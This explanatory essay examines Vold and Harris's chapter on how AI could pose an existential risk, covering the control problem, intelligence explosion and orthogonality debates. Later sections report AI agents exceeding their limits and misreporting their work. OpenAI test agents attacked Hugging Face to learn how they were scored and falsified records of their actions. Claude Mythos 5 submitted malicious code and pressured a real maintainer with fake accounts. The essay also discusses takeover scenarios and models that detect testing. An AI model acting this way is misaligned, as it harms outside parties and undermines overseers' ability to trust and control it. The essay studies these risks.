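# Vold and Harris on how artificial intelligence could pose an existential risk

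## What does the chapter count as an existential risk, and how does it sort the routes to one?

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (2021) is a chapter by Karina Vold and Daniel R. Harris in *The Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics*. An existential risk is, roughly, a danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Vold and Harris set out the main arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) poses such a danger and look for weak points in each. They discuss three routes to catastrophe: people lose control of a powerful system, a race to build AI unsettles relations between states, or someone turns AI into a weapon.

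The worry predates AI. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler wrote that machines might one day hold "supremacy over the world and its inhabitants", and in 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing expected them to eventually "take control". Academics mostly left the subject to film-makers until the 2010s, when neural networks with many layers made rapid progress in games, speech and images.

Vold is an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. Harris held a Canadian doctoral fellowship while working on the chapter, and colleagues at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk contributed ideas. In the Future of Life Institute's *Karina Vold* profile, Vold dates the writing to 2019 and says the chapter was meant to persuade philosophers and other academics, who "still needed some convincing", and to be used in university teaching. The 2019 date explains why Vold and Harris describe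 AI systems as limited to particular domains, a description that is now outdated. The chapter came out online in 2021 and in print in 2024, and one library catalogue lists the print version as Harris and Vold (2024).

### Extinction and the broader definitions

Researchers agree that a risk of human extinction is existential, but very few think that only extinction counts. Vold and Harris found only one author who uses the term that narrowly, although others had called the narrow reading the usual one. Some researchers also include the global collapse of civilization. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2002 article is the field's usual starting point, adds any outcome that "permanently and drastically" curtails humanity's potential. Toby Ord's later definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, is similar. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) point out in *Current and Near-Term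 AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that Ord's definition includes dystopias and permanent stagnation. Other writers include suffering risks, meaning outcomes with far more suffering than Earth has ever seen.

Vold and Harris use two dimensions from Bostrom to separate existential risks from ordinary disasters. Scope is the number of people at risk, and severity is how badly the event would affect them. An existential risk is at the extreme of both, affecting all or almost all future generations and causing death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. An asteroid like the one that struck 66 million years ago would qualify. A global catastrophic risk is less extreme on one dimension. Thinning of the ozone layer, for example, affects everybody but less severely, while other disasters are just as deadly but affect a smaller population.

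Vold and Harris deal mostly with extinction because it is the least disputed case. That is a sensible choice for a chapter meant to win over sceptics, but as a result the chapter hardly mentions a future in which billions of people live on with no say over anything important, which Bostrom and Ord would also count as an existential catastrophe.

### Direct and indirect risk

Vold and Harris explain how a catastrophe could kill everyone by drawing on *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020), which describes three layers of defence: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and surviving it and rebuilding. The distinction between direct and indirect risk concerns the third layer. A direct risk has to reach and kill everyone, including submarine crews and isolated peoples. A gamma ray burst that struck the whole planet could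 do that, and so could enough of a deadly toxin in the atmosphere. An indirect risk leaves survivors but removes what they need to survive in the longer term.

Nuclear war is the standard example of an indirect existential risk, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give two versions of it. In one, a faulty warning system sets off a war, smoke and dust cause a nuclear winter, and humanity dies out because the environment can no longer support it. In the other, a conventional war escalates and some people survive, but civilization never recovers, and a later disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided kills the survivors. Vold and Harris note that experts put a fairly low probability on extinction from nuclear war, partly because it would have to happen so indirectly. A more recent review, *Extinction of the human species*, similarly concludes that nuclear war, pandemics and environmental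 degradation justify a great deal of prevention, but that their plausibility as causes of extinction remains unclear.

Vold and Harris hold that direct extinction risks from AI are even less probable than indirect ones. Their use of "indirect" shifts slightly here. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the word to describe how the last survivors die, so an engineered pandemic that spreads to everyone is a direct risk. Vold and Harris imagine someone using AI to invent a deadly airborne virus, and they call the risk from AI indirect because AI is only one link in the causal chain. Both uses are reasonable, but it helps to check which one applies in the chapter, since the second doesn't indicate how many people would survive.

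Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also list a scenario in which an AI system improves itself unexpectedly fast and kills humanity so that nobody can interfere with its objectives. They class this scenario as direct. Vold and Harris treat it as a case of AI turning malicious, and suggest that the system would need something like consciousness or strong intentionality. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the chapter, where they insist that a dangerous system needs neither malice nor consciousness. A system could kill people simply because they stand in the way of its goal.

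### Three routes, three kinds of risk

The classification itself pairs each route with a kind of risk.

| Route | Kind of risk | How the harm arises | New with AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control problem | Accident | A system with a decisive advantage over people behaves in ways its makers did not intend | Yes |
| AI race and global disruption | Structural | AI changes the political and military environment so that states and developers run greater risks | Similar to risks from other technologies, such as nuclear weapons |
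| Weaponization | Misuse | Someone, in most cases, uses AI to do deliberate harm | No; people can weaponize many technologies |

The last column explains why the chapter gives the routes unequal space. In the authors' manuscript, the control problem takes up about thirteen pages, the race about four and weaponization about three. Their reason is that the control problem is new and nobody faced one before people began building intelligent systems, whereas writers on existential risk had already discussed arms races and weapons at length. Vold and Harris add that the two shorter topics are "equally important", so the page count is a poor guide to how dangerous they think each route is.

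Vold and Harris take the labels accident, structural and misuse from Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short piece for the website Lawfare that had a different purpose. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected to the common practice at the time of dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse, because both labels direct attention to the system that failed or the person who abused it, the last step before the harm, when the causes often lie much further back. Their historical example is the European railway network before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilizing their armies. Historians still argue over how much this contributed to the war, but if it did, the railways caused harm while working as designed.

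In their other main example, pressure on engineers contributed to what at first looked like a plain accident. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for an emergency stop, although commentators had blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

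On this account, "structure" is a way of looking at any risk, including accidents and misuse. It covers both how AI changes people's incentives and how existing incentives change the way people build and use AI. Vold and Harris instead make structure one of three categories, and their definition mentions only AI's effect on incentives. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post prepared with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, explains the problem with this: if structure is a perspective, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, because anyone can analyse any risk that way. The three categories help organise a survey chapter, but they also make it easy to forget that commercial or military pressure may lie behind an "accident", a connection Vold and Harris themselves draw when discussing the AI race.

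### The quarrel over "accident"

The machine-learning researcher David Krueger thinks the older division between accident and misuse is harmful. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he argues that most existential risk from AI resembles climate change, in that many people accept a small danger to everyone in exchange for a large benefit to themselves. Calling the result an accident, he argues, excuses developers who knew or should have known of the danger, while calling it misuse suggests that someone wanted to destroy the world, though almost nobody does.

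Several readers replied that calling something an "accident" does not excuse those responsible. John Wentworth said that the word normally brings to mind a painfully obvious risk that nobody dealt with. Rohin Shah pointed to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents while blaming Boeing, and added that "structural" sounds far more like nobody's fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point. Steven Byrnes defended the distinction on practical grounds, saying that newcomers tend to assume that talk of AI killing everyone must be about somebody who wants that to happen, and that they need a word for the case where the developers did not want it.

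The replies are more convincing about the word "accident", but they don't answer Krueger's objection to a two-way division, which Byrnes ended up accepting. Byrnes's example was a war in which both sides use advanced AI and humanity dies in the crossfire, with each system doing roughly what its generals asked. Vold and Harris avoid the strict dichotomy by adding a third category, but their accident category still covers everything from honest surprise to gross recklessness. A commenter on the *Clarifications* post suggested a finer scale from law: intent, a known side effect, recklessness (a known chance of harm), negligence (a chance one should have known about) and, last, accident. Most of what worries Krueger falls in the middle of that scale, and the chapter has no separate category for it.

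### Judging arguments without probabilities

Vold and Harris decline to say how likely any of the routes is. Human extinction has never happened, so there is no record for estimating its frequency, and claims about when or how it might happen are subjective and cannot be tested empirically. Standard risk analysis is therefore of little use. In their view, one can still examine the arguments and separate scenarios that deserve attention, even extremely improbable ones, from science fiction.

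Vold and Harris do not quite keep to this. By the end of their discussion of the control problem, they call it a "(very) low probability risk" because it depends on assumptions about what an advanced system would be motivated to do and what it could do in the world. But nobody can check those assumptions, so they leave the probability unknown. Showing that it is low would take a further argument, which the chapter does not give.

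### Slow routes

Vold and Harris look for scenarios in which AI plays a *sine qua non* role, meaning the catastrophe would not happen without it. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen use a looser criterion. They treat present-day AI as an existential risk factor, Ord's term for something that makes a catastrophe more likely or weakens people's ability to respond. The usual example is a war between great powers. By this criterion, surveillance and disinformation are relevant even if they could never kill everyone.

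Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, goes further and treats the accumulation of smaller disruptions as a route of its own. These disruptions wear down society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Kasirzadeh calls this an accumulative risk and contrasts it with the more familiar decisive risk, an abrupt, large-scale event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In a story set in 2040 that illustrates accumulative risk, AI-driven manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic upheaval and violations of rights have already weakened institutions when a cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people no longer trust official information, governments cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

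An obvious objection is that civilizations have collapsed before and humanity carried on. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. That example shows how fast trouble spreads, but it does little to show that the world could not recover from a collapse, which is what would make the collapse existential.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could disempower people without any collapse. They say economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI became the cheaper and better worker almost everywhere, firms that kept people in charge would lose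 out to firms that did not, and wages would stop being the main way households get money. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies made rich by AI could spend their money on shaping law and opinion, which would weaken the most obvious remedy. People might stay comfortable but lose any power to steer the economy or, in the harsher version, become unable to afford land, energy or food.

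The process Kulveit and colleagues describe fits Vold and Harris's definition of structural risk better than it fits accident or misuse, because no system has to malfunction or seek power and nobody has to intend harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had already listed labour displacement and monopolies among AI's possible structural effects in 2019. Vold and Harris instead discuss safety corner-cutting, military conflict and nuclear deterrence under this heading, as one would expect given their focus on extinction. Kulveit and colleagues think their process could also end in extinction, but they count the permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe even without it. Later classifications include this kind of process. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), for example, has a separate pathway for gradual loss of control, with many agents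 involved and no harmful intent.

The slow routes have also drawn criticism from Jedlička (2026). In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe societies sliding towards disaster almost without opposition, through feedback loops that only make matters worse. Jedlička argues that real societies notice what is happening to them, organize, strike and pass laws, and that expectations about AI may set off conflict well before the technology matures. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, but they argue that pressure in one domain undermines resistance in the others. Jedlička is probably right that they treat this too briefly. The criticism makes their path less certain, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and the major social conflict that Jedlička expects would bring its own dangers.

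Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, avoid leaving out a route to catastrophe by classifying the ways humanity could survive instead. They start from the premises that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful systems will destroy humanity, and identify four ways one of these could fail. The science may prove too hard, or humanity may ban the research. If powerful systems are built anyway, their goals may lead them to spare people, or people may reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Cappelen and colleagues set aside how exactly AI would destroy humanity. They also count near-extinction and loss of autonomy as failures to survive and, unlike Vold and Harris, estimate the probability of doom. Vold and Harris treat an AI race as a route to catastrophe, whereas Cappelen and colleagues treat it as the main reason to doubt that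 a ban would hold.

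## Could an AI system escape human control?

Cappelen and colleagues take it as a premise that AI systems will become extremely powerful. The control problem argument, as Vold and Harris call it, needs only the possibility of such a system. The name refers to the danger that people cannot control an AI system with a decisive advantage over them. Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had each defended the idea at book length, but hardly anybody had written it out step by step. Vold and Harris do so in four premises (P) and three conclusions (C). In close paraphrase:

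1. P1: People could build an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage over every other form of intelligence.
2. P2: If a system has such an advantage over human intelligence, people may be unable to control it.
3. C1: So people could build an AI system that they cannot control (from P1 and P2).
4. P3: How intelligent an AI system is does not logically settle what goals it has.
5. C2: So people could build an AI system that they cannot control and whose goals do not fit human values (from C1 and P3).
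6. P4: AI systems are likely to end up pursuing some of the same instrumental subgoals (things useful as a means to other goals), including some that work against human interests.
7. C3: So people could build AI systems that threaten humanity's existence (from C2 and P4).

P3 rests on the orthogonality thesis and P4 on the instrumental convergence thesis. Both theses concern what an uncontrolled system would do, so they matter only if people could lose control of an AI system.

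The wording of the first three lines is cautious and slightly uneven. In P2, people "may" be unable to control the system, but C1 omits the "may". The premises support only the claim that people could build a system they might fail to control. That is enough for an argument about risk, but C1 could be true even if the danger were tiny. The argument's strength depends largely on how good the reasons for P1 and P2 are.

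### The intelligence explosion

The traditional case for P1 is the intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI systems build ever more intelligent successors. It ends in superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The mathematician I. J. Good set out the reasoning in 1965. If people built a machine that surpassed them at every intellectual activity, it would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine than they could, and so one better than itself. That successor would be an even better designer and could do the same.

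In his argument, Good doesn't specify how large each improvement would be. If successive gains were 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, each machine would be better than the last, but the total improvement would never reach 25%. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a later review of the philosophical arguments, Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini explain how David Chalmers and Bostrom tried to fill this gap.

Chalmers's version has three stages: human-level AI, then AI that surpasses most humans ("AI+"), then AI far above human level ("AI++"). The last step depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Bostrom works with two quantities. Optimization power, $O$, is the amount of effort going into improving AI, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance, $R$, is how strongly the problem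 resists that effort. Intelligence $I$ then grows at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}.$$

Once AI systems supply most of the effort to improve AI, a point Bostrom calls crossover, that effort ($O$) rises roughly in proportion to the systems' intelligence ($I$). If the difficulty of further improvement ($R$) stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If difficulty rises at the same rate as intelligence, progress is steady, and if it rises faster, progress slows.

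The philosopher David Thorstad objects that Chalmers gives too little support for proportionality and that Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance are unconvincing. Bales and colleagues raise the more basic difficulty that "proportionate" makes sense only if intelligence has something like a numerical scale, and it may only be possible to say that one system is more intelligent than another. Still, they think the thesis is less outlandish than it looks, because it need only hold long enough to reach AI++, and the gains could come slowly and through human engineers who pick up ideas from the systems they use. The argument also doesn't need a general notion of intelligence. It would be enough if gains in skill at designing and training AI systems led to further gains in that skill.

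Vold and Harris mention more modest starting points for an intelligence explosion than Good's machine, which already surpasses people at everything. An explosion might begin with artificial general intelligence, a system that applies the same core abilities to a wide range of tasks, or with what Bostrom calls a "seed AI", which need only be able to improve its own architecture. They think even a narrow system, good only at particular tasks, might be enough. They give the example of AlphaZero, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind that improved at board games by playing against itself, though they concede in a footnote that AlphaZero could not itself set off an explosion. The example is also weak because self-play made AlphaZero better at games but no better at designing game-playing programs, since its engineers had fixed the learning method in advance.

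### Two meanings of a decisive advantage

The narrow route relies on an unusual definition of a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom defines it as a lead large enough for "complete world domination". Vold and Harris require only ability well above human level in some relevant domains, with enough power to change the world.

This weaker sense makes P1 much easier to accept. Software already far outperforms people in some domains, and people need only decide to connect it to a market or a weapons system. But P2 becomes harder to defend. In Bostrom's sense, P2 is almost true by definition, because people could hardly force a system that could dominate the world to do anything. But people do control many machines that outperform them at something. An exchange can suspend a trading program, for example, even though the program is faster than any trader. Anyone who accepts P1 in the weaker sense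 therefore needs reasons for P2 that don't assume the system could take over the world.

### Why an explosion might not happen

A system that could design a better version of itself might not do so. Vold and Harris, drawing on Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, argue that almost any advanced system has a reason to improve its own reasoning, because better reasoning helps with almost any goal. Bales and colleagues report a counterargument from the legal scholar Peter Salib. A system that cannot be sure of controlling its improved successor's goals would face a control problem of its own, which gives it a reason not to build one.

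Even a system that tried to improve itself might fail. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, speculated that every form of intelligence may run into a "wall-of-complexity" because problems grow exponentially harder. That might partly explain why animals with bigger brains than ours are not cleverer. Chalmers lists other obstacles, which he calls "defeaters". Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a shortage of the resources needed for an upgrade. Motivational defeaters include disinclination, for instance because the drawbacks of further improvements outweigh the benefits, and active prevention, as when designers give a system a contrary motive.

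Vold and Harris reply that a defender of the argument must show that such obstacles are unlikely, or at least that they might be absent. They agree with Chalmers that no knockdown argument rules them out. They conclude that an intelligence explosion is neither inevitable nor impossible, which is all P1 requires. They attribute the stalemate to the difficulty of predicting what would motivate a future system. That explanation fits disinclination well enough, but not Bengio's wall or a shortage of chips, which have nothing to do with motivation. People can look for signs of those two obstacles by watching whether progress slows as AI improves.

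Bales and colleagues doubt that the defeaters are very reassuring. A disaster bad enough to end AI progress permanently would probably be a global catastrophe itself. Attempts to prevent further progress are likely to be local and temporary as long as states and companies have strong incentives to continue and no world body can enforce a ban.

### AI that helps to build AI

In another footnote, Vold and Harris set aside systems that people deliberately engineer to improve themselves, since such systems would obviously do so. That case is now the closest to what is happening, although people still take part at every stage. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, began to report how much of its AI research is done by AI in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads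 a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, Claude led 26% of that research and development in August, up from 1% in March, and collaborated with people on more than 90% of it. Claude did not work fully autonomously on any part. The 26% is a rough figure because it is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, but so steep a rise in five months is hard to attribute to rating error.

Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believe that help from AI explains much of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative,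 and that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders cannot properly check these conclusions.

These findings largely remove the objection that a system might not want to improve itself, since a company that wants the improvement can assign it the work. Vold and Harris mention this possibility, citing the engineer Eric Drexler. The findings are also evidence that complexity will not halt improvement near present abilities. The feedback that Good described has begun, but the findings do not show an intelligence explosion, because people still lead most of the work and one doubling is too little evidence to tell whether gains will stay proportionate.

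The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which AI improves itself fully and only computing power limits the pace. Rare cases of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended, could compound from one generation to the next, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". Anthropic already screens its agents' actions automatically. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work on its main internal platform at any time. The screening blocked roughly one in 47,000 of their more than a billion decisions that month, or over 21,000 actions.

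Some developers are now considering what Chalmers would call active prevention. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A laboratory would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan warns that pretraining loss does not capture anything a model learns later, through reinforcement learning, including much of its skill at coding and science. The proposal also depends on each laboratory keeping its own commitment, which is the weakness Bales and colleagues expected.

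### Gorillas and Go

For P2, Vold and Harris use a comparison that Bostrom and Russell both make. Gorillas' survival now depends more on people than on gorillas, supposedly because people are more intelligent. If an AI system had a similar advantage over people, humanity's future might depend on what the system did. Russell calls this the gorilla problem.

Unlike gorillas, which did not design humans, people choose how to train an AI system, can test it before they release it, and begin with the power to switch it off. Vold and Harris acknowledge this advantage later in the chapter. Bales and colleagues add that companies have a commercial interest in avoiding disasters, but argue that good intentions help only if developers can foresee how a system will misbehave. Developers who use reinforcement learning reward results and leave the system to find its own way of achieving them, so they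 understand their product much less than the word "design" suggests. The gorilla comparison also understates the danger that a large population of capable systems could appear very quickly, because developers can copy software cheaply. Such a population might gain power through numbers even if no single system were far cleverer than a person.

The comparison shows that an intelligence gap can leave the weaker side dependent on the stronger, but not that this must happen when the weaker side builds the stronger one and anticipates its arrival.

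The more direct argument for P2 is that advanced systems are opaque and unpredictable. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go with moves that its engineers and expert players had not foreseen and struggled to interpret. Vold and Harris argue that such a system might get out of control before anyone realized. But only AlphaGo's moves were unpredictable. Everyone knew it was playing to win, and its engineers could have stopped the match at any time. Unpredictability threatens control when a system can act on the world faster than people can check what it is doing.

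Vold and Harris take from Drexler and Russell a later view that people could lose control of AI without any superintelligence. Russell thinks people have been safe so far because AI systems have had limited abilities and limited means of affecting the real world. Even a narrow system could be dangerous if it were in charge of something critical, such as stock markets or military decisions.

### The Hugging Face incident

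In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps on their own. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They recognized that this was outside their assigned tasks. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for another way to get a passing score. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Some agents also falsified small parts of the records of their own actions.

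This incident is better evidence for P2 than AlphaGo. People had built these agents and were testing them, yet for several days the agents did things together that nobody had asked for or, apparently, foreseen. None of it required superintelligence or any wish for power. But the loss of control was limited. Activity fell sharply after many of the agents' runs ended, although METR does not know why so many ended at about the same time. The incident therefore supports the Drexler and Russell version of C1, in which control can fail in a particular setting. An existential catastrophe would require a lasting loss of control, which is a much larger claim.

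### How likely is a lasting loss of control?

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks the larger claim could soon come true. In his Hinton Lectures, given in Toronto in November 2026 and quoted by Wells (2026) in *Driverless*, he put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues at full speed. By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge, and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the US military. This is much closer to Bostrom's decisive advantage than to Vold and Harris's. In an interview with Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%. For comparison, Bales and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith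 of more than 10% by 2070.

Christiano's figures are personal judgements, but his reasons for them can be examined separately. One is that AI systems can notice when people are testing them and adjust their behaviour, so a good test result may be misleading. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's further argument that a capable system could recruit human allies and exploit uncertainty about whether AI, a company or a government was to blame for a crisis. If so, the off switch is less of an advantage than it seems, because people would first have to agree to use it.

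Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject this whole picture. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and object to the common tendency to treat it as "akin to a separate species", as the gorilla comparison does. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and think doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, and argue that institutions can limit its power even as its capability increases.

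The Hugging Face incident fits part of each account. A gap in OpenAI's isolation of its agents let them communicate, and engineers know how to close such gaps, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But nobody had given the agents permission to attack another company. They gained that power by using their capabilities, so capability and power are harder to separate than Narayanan and Kapoor's argument requires. Ordinary safeguards also take time to get right, and faster AI development leaves less time. Current models may still be safe enough. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

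## Would an AI system beyond our control endanger humanity?

Losing control of an AI system is dangerous only if the system then does something harmful. Russell gives an example. People ask a very capable machine to reverse the ocean acidification caused by rising carbon dioxide. It invents a catalyst that sets off a fast reaction between sea and air. The oceans recover, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people slowly suffocate.

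If C1 is true, people could build a machine like this and be unable to stop it. If P3 is true, the machine's skill at chemistry does not determine whether it cares about the air. Together, C1 and P3 are supposed to lead to C2, an uncontrollable system whose goals do not fit human values. Under P4, the machine would probably also adopt useful subgoals, such as seizing raw materials or preventing anyone from stopping the reaction. Russell's story does not need P4, because achieving the machine's goal is already lethal, but P4 matters more for goals that look harmless.

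### Would a superintelligence know better?

In the orthogonality thesis, which supports P3, Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end.

Many people find the thesis hard to believe. Vold and Harris cite the psychologist Steven Pinker, who calls the idea of a superintelligence with such tunnel vision "self-refuting", and Richard Loosemore, who calls it the "fallacy of dumb superintelligence". The science writer Michael Chorost responds to Bostrom's example of an AI that covers the Earth in solar panels. He argues that by the time a machine can imagine doing that, it will know it is wrong. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger expects a superintelligence to be better than people at moral thinking and therefore benevolent. People still raise this objection. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025)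 quotes a 2024 interview in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values".

A machine that could design the ocean catalyst would surely know that people need oxygen, but there is disagreement over whether that knowledge would change what it does. Vold and Harris answer with Hume's point, which they take from Bostrom, that statements about how things are do not entail statements about how they ought to be. A machine could know all of chemistry and physiology without concluding that it shouldn't suffocate people.

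This reply is weaker than it was, because a model trained on human writing can learn what people consider wrong the same way it learns everything else, without deducing morality from chemistry. Hume also argued that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, and this idea is more useful here. A con artist, for example, can understand what a victim wants without wanting to provide it. Bostrom says this idea can support the orthogonality thesis, but the thesis does not depend on it.

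### The model that attacked a software project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access, its cyber safeguards were off, and in nine of 43 runs it went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst run it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

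Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then replayed the episode in simulation. To a summary of the model's work up to just before it submitted the code, they added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation. After about four insertions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, yet with all 16 it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in situations where, when asked separately, they said that this would harm real people. For some of them, this gap between answers and actions largely disappeared when the researchers asked only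 whether the maintainer was real.

During the task, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the maintainer was simulated, usually on poor grounds, so it is not a clear case of a model that knows it is hurting someone and doesn't care. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers keep such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues think this supports the hypothesis of "motivated reasoning", in which the model wrongly concludes that its chosen approach is acceptable.

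P3 is a claim about logic and doesn't need experimental support, but the experiment does count against Chorost's confidence that a system able to recognize a wrong would avoid it. Mythos 5 could recognize the harm when somebody asked, but mostly failed to use that knowledge when it had a task to finish. Greater intelligence might make a system more likely to act on what it recognizes. One newer model, Opus 5.5, did not attack, although the researchers suspect this was partly because it more often noticed that someone might be testing its alignment.

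### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise a different objection, to a simpler argument. Its premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises but think the conclusion doesn't follow, because "intelligence" changes meaning between them. The first premise is about general intelligence, the human kind but more of it, while the second is only about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end.

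Müller and Cannon think that using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout doesn't help the argument. People have general intelligence, and they sometimes reflect on their goals and change them, so orthogonality looks doubtful for general intelligence. A purely instrumental system, however, may never become dangerous. A program that plays Go superbly has no information about anything beyond the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why a system able to reason about things so far outside the game could not also realize that some things matter more than winning at Go.

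Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that it could consider that thought without accepting it. If "better" means "more wins at Go", the thought is false. Häggström regards all intelligence as instrumental, including the ability to reflect on goals. A system that considers replacing its goal with another needs a standard for comparing the two, and its only standard is the goal it already has. A machine built to maximize paperclips would switch to protecting ecosystems only if switching would produce more paperclips. It normally wouldn't, so the machine would keep its goal unless, for example, a stronger AI offered it a mountain of paperclips to switch.

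As Häggström admits, this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that a system can have a stable final goal of this kind. The assumption would fail if three disputed claims were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts it, but does not rule it out. Even if all three were true, people might not be safe, because if pleasure were all that mattered, a perfectly moral machine might have reason to replace humans with something that experienced more pleasure per kilogram.

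Häggström has the stronger case on validity. But the paperclip machine has a single fixed goal by assumption, and whether trained systems have anything similar is an open empirical question.

Much of this dispute does not apply to the chapter. Vold and Harris explicitly use the instrumental sense in P3 and do not mention intelligence in C1. They also allow that a system with an advantage in only a few domains could escape control. A hacking system might do so through speed and skill, without general intelligence, and Müller and Cannon accept that such a system could cause very significant damage. Müller and Cannon's objection applies to the chapter only when someone defends C1 by appealing to a superintelligence that surpasses people in virtually every domain, since ethics is one of those domains.

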